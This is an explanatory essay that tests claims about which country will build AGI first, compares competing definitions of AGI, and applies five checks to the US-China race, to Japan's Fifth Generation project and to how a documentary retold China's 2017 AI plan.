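# Claims about which country will build artificial general intelligence first, and how they are reported

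## What it means to say that a country will build AGI first, and how to check it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, are trying to build one or think they already have. Politicians, company heads, journalists and film-makers often say that the United States and China are racing to build AGI first, that one of them is ahead, or that one of them will win. These statements are race claims, and governments rely on them. For example, the White House titled its 2025 plan for AI policy "Winning the Race".

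Claims about the AI race contradict one another. President Trump says "We are leading China by a lot" in a clip that opens *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast episode from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Nolan (2025) reports in *Is China about to win the AI race* that Jensen Huang, who runs the American chip-maker Nvidia, said in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", then softened this to China being "nanoseconds behind America". Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is no race to win.

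In September 2026, after the American company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". Taken at face value, this means the United States had won the race that, ten months earlier, he had expected China to win, though he may well have meant something other than AGI by "the AI race".

### Four statements that race claims mix

Much of the contradiction goes away once one asks which of these a speaker is talking about:

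- who has the best models now
- who is trying to build AGI
- who will reach it first
- whether being first matters

Trump was talking about the present and Huang about the future. Huang's reasons were Western cynicism, export restrictions and Chinese companies' easy access to energy, none of which is about whose models are better today, so both men could be right. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken both positions, which are consistent if the US is ahead now but could lose its lead. In the Brookings clips he says China is "trailing substantially", and in June 2026, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (2026), he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI.

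A lead in AI can be lost. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Arbel and Tokson recall that OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Anyone who claims that the country ahead now will be first to AGI needs some reason to think that its lead will last and that the methods behind it are the ones that lead to AGI, but most people who make the claim don't give one.

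Which country will build AGI first is a separate question from which countries are trying to build it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool across the economy and are not pursuing AGI (Chan 2026, written testimony). If he is right, the United States may well build AGI first, but "winning" would be an odd word for it because Chinese policymakers were not pursuing the same goal.

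On whether being first matters, Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the two countries, including races to invent the best systems, get AI into the armed forces and intelligence services, get it into the economy, and shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could win one of these races and lose the others.

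### Three definitions, and how they pick different winners

An early use of the term AGI was in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on technology and international security. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a survey of definitions, quotes his description of systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists from 2001. Many more definitions have appeared since then, and some are harder to meet than others.

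The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sets a very high bar for AGI in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Alongside a recommendation that the United States fund a programme to acquire AGI, the commission defines it as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition combines two standards. The second, beating the best living person at everything, is higher than the first and close to superintelligence, the usual word for a system far more capable than any person at nearly all cognitive tasks.

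OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without ever proving a theorem, but it would have to do jobs without close supervision.

Legg now uses a scale, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes its two lower points. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have managed, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

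In one hypothetical case, an American company releases a system in 2027 that can do the everyday mental work of an ordinary adult, such as filling in a tax return, planning a journey and learning a card game from the rules. However, the system loses track of its task when left alone for a week, and it has never produced an original idea. The company publishes the system's trained parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can run and modify. A Chinese company then spends two years making the system more reliable, until it can work unattended and outperforms people at most paid jobs.

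Everyone agrees on what the system can do, but they name different winners because they define AGI differently. By Legg's minimal bar, the United States built AGI first, in 2027. By the definition in OpenAI's charter, the American release was not AGI, and China built it first, in 2029. By the commission's definition, nobody has built AGI yet, because many physicists and novelists are still better than the system at their work.

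In September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Huang agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. The results it collects are impressive, but it is hard to tell from them whether Astra is AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning between steps. The benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Later that month, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), an Associated Press report, still described the countries as racing to build more powerful models, although the race to AGI would already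 have been over if Huang and Brockman were right.

Even colleagues define AGI differently. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves the term for human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also at DeepMind, write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress and that this ambiguity "fuels subjective claims". One attempt to set a standard, *A Definition of AGI*, puts the bar at a well-educated adult, scored with a psychological model of human abilities. Politicians who talk about AGI have usually not chosen a standard.

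### Which country a laboratory belongs to

Companies, rather than countries, build these models, and some companies are hard to assign to one country. DeepMind began in London and still has its headquarters there, but Google, an American company, bought it in 2014. If Google DeepMind built AGI, the British government could correctly say that it had happened in Britain, and the American government could correctly say that an American company owned it.

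Like the companies, the models are hard to sort by nationality. Arbel and Tokson note that the Chinese company DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American company Cursor adapted a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and presented the resulting coding model as its own. Graylin also observes that most Chinese models run on Nvidia's chips and that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China.

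Neither country acts as a single team. Kyle Chan describes a race among the American laboratories themselves, and Graylin describes Chinese companies that fight each other for survival far more than they coordinate against anyone abroad. Graylin says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025. But he adds that the Chinese state can still direct these companies when it thinks national interests are at stake, and that it has recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

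The right rule for assigning a company to a country probably depends on why the speaker thinks being first matters. If the worry is military, the rule should reflect which government could take control of the system, and that depends more on where the owner and the data centres are than on the researchers' nationalities. If the speaker cares about economic growth, it may matter more who can use the system cheaply, and by that measure an open-weight model doesn't belong to any one country.

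### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson's case against the race rests on more than definitions. They argue that AI development has no single moment like the Moon landing, only a continuing build-up of capabilities, and that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's progress also moves its rivals forward. Their best example is o1, the model OpenAI used in September 2024 to show that a system becomes much more capable when it reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

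They admit that some technologies spread slowly. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have given their makers leads lasting decades, because those leads depend on factories and skills that nobody can download. They think AI is mostly different, so a country could win for good only by permanently disabling the other side, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Few people who talk about winning the race say they mean this.

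Some people who speak of a race to AGI do have something like a finish line in mind, the point at which nobody can catch up with the leader. This is called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition used the phrase "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning before arguing against it. According to this reasoning, a state that controls AGI while its rivals do not can automate most labour, including research. Its economy and technology then grow far ahead of everyone else's, which gives it military superiority. The paper accepts that such a goal would make "race" the right word, and notes that nobody speaks of a GDP race because it would have no goal.

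The dispute is then about whether a lead of months could grow into one of that size. The mechanism usually proposed is self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which do the next round faster. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns on research normally diminish, that chips and electricity will limit the pace, and that rivals will catch up soon after their own systems start the same process. They grant that the answer changes if the returns are exponential.

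How much of an advantage a lead gives depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every *d* months in both countries and that one of them is *L* months ahead. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) for as long as both keep up that pace. With a six-month lead, the factor is about 1.4 if capability doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month. The same lead could therefore be a small advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how fast the doublings come once AI does most of the research and how long they continue, and nobody knows either number.

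A country would still have to turn even a large factor into power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough, and suggest that a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. They also think the rival would respond. It could sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of security against such theft. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from another Washington think tank, adds that a state would gain influence from AGI only after applying it to useful tasks at a bearable cost, and that AGI's arrival might be "neither discrete nor observable". R. David Edelman, Chan's fellow guest on the Brookings podcast, likewise said that there would be no "big memo once we reach AGI".

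Arbel and Tokson's argument is weaker for superintelligence. They concede that its strategic advantages are "potentially enormous", but object that it would be reckless to build it before anyone knows how to control it. That may well be right, but a reason not to race doesn't show that the race has no finish line. Their objection works best against people who treat AGI itself as the finish line and don't explain what advantage would follow. When someone does describe a decisive advantage, the open question is how large it would be and how quickly it would come, which neither side can settle yet.

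### The position in December 2026

American companies have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Estimates of the gap vary with the measure and the person making them. Edelman offered "Three months, six months, 18 months", Graylin says two to three, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap is "narrow and fragile". These comparisons cover only current public models, and companies keep stronger ones in-house. For example, OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, came from an internal system more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

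### Five checks

A reader can put the same five questions to any race claim, and to any claim that there is no race.

1. What is it that someone is going to build? "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" are different things, and a speaker who moves between them can be right about one and wrong about the others. If the word is AGI, the definition decides who could be first.

2. Who counts as building it? The answer might be a government, a company, a company's foreign owner, or whoever adapts someone else's open-weight model. A claim about "China" that rests on the work of one private company needs an argument for why the company stands for the country.

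3. What evidence does the speaker offer, and can a reader trace it to where it began? Trump's "by a lot" came with no figure in the clip. A figure is better, but 3 percent of a benchmark score and three months of delay are different quantities, and neither is much use until one knows which models someone compared, on what test and when.

4. What does the speaker stand to gain? "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks said of Washington in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article that lists government contracts, looser regulation and investment returns among the possible rewards. Nvidia sells chips, and Huang complained of export restrictions in the same breath as he predicted a Chinese victory. Sceptics have interests as well. Graylin, who wants narrower controls, spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses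 in China. A stake does not make a claim false, but it is a good reason to go back to the evidence.

5. What outcome would prove the claim wrong? Huang's prediction had no date and no event attached, so nothing that happens can refute it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks this is typical of promises about AGI, which sit so far off in a vague future that nobody can verify them now. The remedy is to fix resolution criteria in advance, meaning the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for example, have proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. With their list one could say: "Before the end of 2028, a model from a company with its headquarters in China will complete eight of these ten tasks, and no model from an American-owned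 company will have done so earlier." That sentence might turn out to be false, and everyone would be able to tell.

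## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1992

In 1983 two American authors warned that Japan would soon lead the world in intelligent machines, perhaps by the mid-1990s. The term AGI was not yet in use, but the warning was much like today's claims about an AGI race, and its date has passed, so it can be compared with what happened.

### What Japan set out to build

The industry grouped computers into generations by their components, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips of growing density. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a fifth generation that would differ in what it could do. JIPDEC, a non-profit computing centre with government and industry support, published the plan in its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981). The report described machines whose intelligence would "approach that of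 a human being" and which would raise productivity in farming, fishing and offices. The planners also thought it was time for Japan, which had caught up by following other countries, to lead.

*Aim of the Project*, a statement by ICOT, the institute that ran the work, names logical inference from stored knowledge as the core function of the new computers. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer writes down facts and rules, rather than the ordered steps used in most programs, and the machine works out what follows. Given that Anna is Ben's parent, Ben is Carla's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can infer that Anna is Carla's grandparent. Each such step is a logical inference, and engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. A machine can often try many rules independently, so the planners hoped to gain speed by running about a thousand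 processors in parallel.

JIPDEC attached numbers to much of this. Among its final targets were:

- translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of a human translator's cost
- a typewriter that takes dictation, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words
- a program that plays the board game Go at about amateur grade 1
- an inference machine running at 100 million to a billion LIPS, when existing machines managed 10,000 to 100,000

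MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in April 1982 to do the work. The schedule allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype. According to Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist who helped plan the project, the ministry spent about 8 billion yen on the first stage, 22 billion on the second, 21 billion on the third and 3.6 billion on an added eleventh year (reported in Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. MITI negotiated the budget each year rather than committing the money in advance, and according to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the detailed plan for each stage depended on the results of the previous one.

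### The claim that Japan would win

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published the book *The Fifth Generation*. Their magazine article *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) sets out the book's argument that knowledge would matter more to a nation's wealth than land, labour or capital. They argued that a country with machines that could process knowledge would turn a small advantage into a "big, powerful, and eventually decisive" one, which is close to what people now call a decisive strategic advantage. In their view, Japan had grasped this and the United States had no plan, so Japan would gain an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world".

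Most of their evidence was about what Japan intended. They quoted the official plan at length and reported that the government would spend about $450 million over the decade and that companies would match and perhaps double that amount. They also pointed to Japan's newspaper circulation, its schoolchildren's results in mathematics and its lack of natural resources, which they believed left the country no other way to prosper.

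*The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, describes their visit in August 1982 to ICOT, the project's research institute in Tokyo. Forty researchers shared long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and four terminals connected to a machine elsewhere. The visitors conceded that most American graduate students would have scorned this equipment. They were far more impressed by the director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, and wrote, "If it can be done, Fuchi will do it." When his hardware team brought him a two-year schedule that the team already thought reckless, he told them to do it in a year and a half.

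In *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck urged the United States to build "a national center for knowledge technology" that would gather up all knowledge and distribute it. Lehmann-Haupt (1983) quoted the phrase in his New York Times review of the book. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, reviewing it for The New York Review of Books, described their proposal as an American project on the scale of the Moon landing.

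The press passed most of this on without checking it. Compute! (1983), a magazine for home computer users, reported that, according to the book, Japan had begun a ten-year "crash program" for a new kind of supercomputer. Lehmann-Haupt repeated the warning that America might become "the first great post-industrial agrarian society", and recommended the book whether or not "the apocalypse it foresees" was real. Newsweek put the project on its cover in July 1983, and the passage Weizenbaum quotes from the magazine's coverage is about robot weapons.

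MITI was separately funding a supercomputer for fast scientific arithmetic. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines complained that much of the press coverage confused this programme with the Fifth Generation project. A reader could easily have taken progress on either one as evidence of progress on the other.

### What the United States and Britain did about it

Japan had alarmed Western governments and companies before the book appeared, by announcing its plans at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. A British delegation of academics, civil servants and business people attended. Britain then set up the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for information technology research that ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million, £200 million of it public money.

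In the United States, a group of companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a member-funded research consortium in Austin, Texas. The Department of Defense began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. It spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years, more than twice what the Japanese project cost. One of the initiative's aims was a tank that could navigate by itself.

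### What existed by 1992

The project's engineers built parallel machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models, the largest with 512 processors, about half of the planned thousand.

The project did better on its speed target. Furukawa forecast a future circuit board running at about 20 million logical inferences per second (LIPS), a hundred times as fast as the project's own single-processor boards. This implies about 200,000 LIPS per processor. If all 512 processors ran at that rate, the machine reached about 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the target range. The researchers also wrote an operating system, a new parallel logic language called KL1, and trial programs for chip design, legal reasoning and proving theorems.

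The project never produced the conversational machine. *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that the machine shown to American scientists that year didn't talk, and that the project's leaders admitted falling short of their original hopes for AI. Fuchi said that parallel processing was now the main goal, and that by this measure progress was very satisfactory. Computer scientists at the American laboratory hosting the demonstration were impressed and thought the project was roughly on track. The article also called the project a "multibillion-dollar effort", which would be several times what Japan spent.

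*The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, by Watkins, reproduces a 1992 New York Times story headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". The story reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners, but it was hard to use because most of it ran only on the project's special machines. Japan paid for two more years of work, largely to make the software run on ordinary computers.

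Defenders of the project argued that it had trained engineers. The Times put the number at "hundreds, perhaps thousands", though Ishikawa counts only around 100 young engineers on the project itself. Another defender, Bibel (1992), conceded in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the economic impact so far was "probably close to zero" but thought this the wrong test for basic research. He added that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets.

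Bibel was partly right. Furukawa lists goals much narrower than the hopes in the press, namely a set of hardware and software technologies and a prototype with a thousand processors. But JIPDEC had set numerical targets for translation, dictation and Go in 1981, so the public did not invent the broader hopes. The project did well as research in parallel logic programming, but it failed to build the machines described in the 1981 report.

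### The five checks applied

The goal of the race was vague and changed from one account to the next. JIPDEC wrote about machines that would approach human intelligence, Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote about machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence", and Compute! wrote about a supercomputer. In today's terms, the first is close to AGI, the second is close to superintelligence, and the third is a fast computer.

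Calling the builder "Japan" was also misleading, because the work was done by one institute with about forty engineers on loan from eight companies and two national laboratories. Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves reported that some of these companies expected an international embarrassment and had sent people only under pressure from MITI. Ahl (1984) interviewed Fuchi for *Progress on the project* and found enthusiasm growing in industry by April 1984, but the companies had still contributed only staff time and no money. The forecast of $450 million in government spending proved quite accurate, but the matching sum from industry never came, and MITI covered the whole budget.

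The evidence for the forecast was easy to trace to the Japanese government's own description of what it hoped to do. Japan's success with cars and memory chips made that plan more believable, as Gaines noted, but other countries already knew how to make those products. Fuchi's energy was a reason to expect hard work, but it was not evidence that logical inference would produce a machine that understands speech. When Weizenbaum questioned the forecast, Feigenbaum and McCorduck's reply, in their December 1983 exchange with him, consisted of jokes.

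Feigenbaum stood to gain from the national effort he proposed. He had co-founded two companies that sold expert systems, and the effort would have brought a lot of money into his field. Lehmann-Haupt mentioned one of the companies, but as a credential. Other researchers stood to gain as well. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and a colleague of Feigenbaum's at Stanford, observed in his review, *The Fifth Generation* (McCarthy, 1984), that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their governments. The Japanese planners were also asking for public money.

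Feigenbaum and McCorduck did better than Huang did in 2025 on the last check, whether it is clear what would prove the claim wrong. They gave a rough date, and the Japanese plan supplied numbers. They made their claim harder to disprove by writing that even partial success would give Japan "distant leadership" in the world's information business. That prediction still proved testable when Japan had a partial success and no such leadership followed.

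One could still defend the book as a warning that worked, since the United States did respond, and its spending may have helped American companies. But that spending can't explain why the Japanese machines could never translate or converse, or why Japanese companies didn't want the technology.

### What a reader could have known in 1983

A careful reader at the time had good reason for doubt, because the project's ten-year schedule depended on an untested method. Furukawa later wrote that there had been no systematic research based on Prolog before the project began. The team soon found that Prolog could not describe processes running at the same time, a serious flaw in a language for parallel machines, and had to design a replacement. An outsider could hardly have predicted that particular problem.

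Two forecasts from early in the project hold up well. In a review drafted in November 1983 and published in the magazine Reason in April 1984, McCarthy expected the parallel machines to succeed because building them was straightforward engineering. He doubted the grander goals because some of them, such as common sense, needed scientific discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". Weizenbaum predicted in October 1983 that Japan would build remarkable hardware, but "nothing radically in advance of American designs".

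Even Fuchi told Ahl that it was unrealistic to expect the applications in Feigenbaum's book, such as better yields for fishing fleets, from the project's first ten years. According to Ahl, the project's budget was about $2 million in its first year and about $22 million in 1984, when IBM alone was spending some $1.5 billion a year on research and development. The budget was public, so journalists could have questioned how such a small project would overtake a whole industry.

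Other causes of the failure are clear only in hindsight. The Times wrote that the project's technical approach had seemed wise in 1982 but ended up at odds with the direction of the computer industry. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that cheap standard workstations overtook specialised machines, both American and Japanese. It would also have been hard to guess in 1983 that the most capable AI systems would learn from enormous amounts of text instead of applying rules that people had written.

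### Why the failure does not settle later claims

Weizenbaum was right about the Japanese project, but he also called the ambition to have machines handle the whole range of human problems "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". AI systems now translate, hold spoken conversations and beat the best Go players, so they have passed several of the targets that Japan missed. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong about the country, the method and the date, but much more accurate in predicting that such machines would come and that governments would care who had them.

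A single failure is also weak evidence of how often such predictions fail. People retell the Fifth Generation story because it ended badly. A prediction in 1970 that Japan would overtake Western carmakers because of its industrial policy and schools would have relied on much the same reasoning and been right.

The evidence can also differ. In 1983 Japan had a plan and no machine, whereas anyone can now test Chinese and American models side by side. Such tests are better evidence than a plan, though they don't show who will build AGI first. "They said the same about Japan" is a fair reply to someone who treats China's 2017 AI plan as a forecast of what China will achieve, but not to someone who has compared the models.

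## China's 2017 AI plan and its retelling in documentaries

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for artificial intelligence with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. People who say China is racing to overtake the United States often cite the plan. Frontline's *In the Age of AI* (2019), a two-hour American public television documentary, covers the plan in two sentences. The narrator says that Xi Jinping announced the plans in 2017 "to an audience of foreign diplomats", and that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2025 and lead the world by 2030.

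The plan and the film's transcript are both online, so anyone can compare them. The film's claim about the 2030 target is reasonably well supported, but its claim about the 2025 target and its story about Xi are not.

### What the plan set out to achieve

A group of specialists in Chinese technology policy translated the plan into English for DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan's technology targets are loosely worded, and the accompanying figures all measure the size of the industry.

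| Year | Target for technology in the plan | Target for the core AI industry | The film's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | not mentioned |
| 2025 | major breakthroughs in theory; "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | China catches up with the United States |
| 2030 | theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China is the "world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) | China leads the world |

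The 2025 target, for some Chinese technologies to reach a world-leading level, would be easy to meet. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council says that China already leads the world in voice and visual recognition. If that was true, some technologies had reached that level eight years early. The plan sets no 2025 goal of catching up with the United States in AI as a whole, which would be far harder.

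The industry targets are easier to check, but they are little help in judging which country is ahead. They imply growth of about 20% a year throughout the 2020s. China could meet all of them and still fall further behind if the American industry grew faster. Japan's planners ran a greater risk of being proved wrong in 1981, when they promised translation at 90% accuracy, because anyone could have tested their machine.

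In the plan, the State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. It listed large stores of data among the country's advantages.

The plan doesn't mention AGI, or the United States by name. Its closest reference to AGI is a research aim for systems that combine people and machines, in which learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The rivalry journalists describe does have a basis in the plan. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to have a first-mover advantage and its armed forces to benefit. It's fair to say that China hopes to pass the United States, since it hopes to become the world's main centre of AI innovation.

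The translators published their own assessment of the plan on the same day as the translation, and they didn't entirely agree with each other. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because the Moon landing had one clear objective. He thought the plan was more like a list for Santa, with phrases added to keep various parts of the bureaucracy happy. He thought its drafters were mostly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, so it would be a mistake to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination. He also expected the government to put real money and effort into it.

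Elsa Kania, who wrote another part of the assessment, took the international side more seriously and thought that China might surpass the United States. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster asked what it would mean for one country to lead in AI. They pointed out that a Chinese company might build the world's best system for understanding Chinese and still be unable to sell it in other languages. They expected China to be among the leaders in several applications by 2030 because of its private companies, and perhaps not because of any government plan. If so, a Chinese lead in 2030 would not show that the plan had worked.

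### The speech in the film

The narrator's two sentences about the plan come between two clips of Xi speaking Chinese. In the first, he says the beginning is the most difficult part. In the second, he talks about cooperation in "frontier areas" such as the digital economy, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

Both lines are from *President Xi's speech at opening of Belt and Road forum* (Xi, 2017), which he gave in Beijing on 14 May 2017 to heads of state, heads of international organisations and other guests from over 100 countries. Xi was calling the beginning of the Belt and Road Initiative difficult, which is China's programme of building railways, ports and other infrastructure abroad. He mentioned AI once, in a list of fields where he wanted the participating countries to work together. He gave no targets for it, and the State Council's plan came out 67 days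 later.

The narrator is roughly right about the audience but wrong about what Xi told it. In the film, the remark about difficult beginnings comes straight after a journalist's comment that the Chinese government "kind of woke up" to AI, so viewers will naturally assume it is also about AI. The film-makers may just have needed footage of Xi mentioning AI in 2017. The two subjects are somewhat connected, since the plan calls for Chinese AI to spread along the Belt and Road. However, it is much more ordinary for a cabinet to send targets to its own ministries, even published ones, than for a president to issue a public challenge by telling the world's diplomats that his country will overtake America.

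### How the date for catching up moved

The New York Times covered the plan on the day of its release, and AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) is nearly identical to the Times article. According to this report, the Chinese government expected its companies and laboratories to match "leading countries like the United States" by 2020. The reference to the United States is the reporter's addition, though a reasonable one. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and the South China Morning Post's *World dominance in three steps* also say China would catch up by 2020. The South China Morning Post's summary of the targets is more accurate than its headline.

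Frontline's version therefore makes the 2025 target much broader than it was and puts the date for catching up five years later than the plan did.

In May 2016, the Chinese government had issued a three-year AI programme, which is available in English from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The programme was supposed to bring China's AI technology and industry to "international parity" by 2018. The 2017 plan set 2020 as the date for much the same goal. A reader who knew this in 2017 would have had good reason to treat the dates as hopes rather than forecasts.

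The plan and the film give different answers about whether China succeeded. Brookings says that in 2026 the United States leads in software and the most sophisticated models, while China leads in "physical AI", which means AI in robots, vehicles and other machines. By that account, China met the plan's 2025 target, since some of its technologies and applications lead the world. But it missed the film's target of catching up with the United States in AI by 2025, at least in the most capable models.

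### Where the "Sputnik moment" came from

AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the best human players of Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Many accounts of Chinese AI policy treat this as similar to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. That launch alarmed Americans, and their government created NASA and began spending heavily on science.

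Accounts disagree about which of two AlphaGo matches was the "Sputnik moment". In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017, in China, it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese teenager who was then the best player in the world, three games to none.

The film places the "Sputnik moment" in Seoul. Paul Mozur of The New York Times says that the government realised it couldn't have a foreign company "showing us up at our own game", and adds, "So we called it 'the Sputnik moment'". By "we" he presumably means his newspaper. The Times report on the plan does use the phrase, relying on two unnamed professors who had advised the government. Both said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. The report next describes the match against Ke Jie, whose live broadcast the Chinese authorities blocked at the last minute. It then calls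 "the event" "a sort of Sputnik moment" that led to new money for AI.

In this sentence, "the event" could mean either match, and it is hard to tell whether the professors or the reporter made the comparison with Sputnik.

Other people dropped the "sort of" when they repeated the story. Quartz stayed close to the original and wrote that the defeats "played a role" in China's ambitions. Two weeks after the plan came out, The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017) reported that the games had "galvanized" the country's politicians. It also said that the two professors had helped to shape the plan, which is more than the Times had said about them.

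Kai-Fu Lee then used the phrase as a chapter title. Lee was born in Taiwan, worked for Apple and Microsoft, ran Google's business in China, and now runs a venture capital fund in Beijing. *Excerpt*, from his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, opens with Ke Jie slumped in his chair, and Lee writes that AlphaGo's victories became China's Sputnik moment. A few paragraphs later he dates the start of China's "artificial-intelligence fever" to the match in Seoul, which more than 280 million Chinese people watched. In Frontline's film he ties the Sputnik moment to the Seoul match alone.

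Readers of the book disagreed about which match was the Sputnik moment. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2018) dates it to 27 May 2017, when Ke lost his last game, and Newsweek (2019) also identifies it as the match against Ke. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center and an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, identify it as the Seoul match. The Belfer Center paper calls the shock "as dramatic as" the launch of Sputnik, although Lee had written that the excitement in China didn't quite rival America's reaction.

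Most of the support for the claim goes back to three people: two anonymous professors and Lee, who watched the reaction from his office in Beijing's technology district. They were in a good position to know, but by 2020 the claim had appeared in newspapers, magazines, a bestseller, a documentary and policy papers, so a reader might have thought it was better supported than it was.

### Whether AlphaGo caused the plan

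The match against Ke Jie almost certainly came too late to have caused the plan. The plan is dated 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke's last game, and is a very long document that many ministries had to agree on. On the day of that game, The New York Times reported that China was already preparing a new multibillion-dollar AI programme and had consulted professors about it. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a lobby group, reposted the report as *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?*. The match may still have helped publicise the plan or made officials keener to release it.

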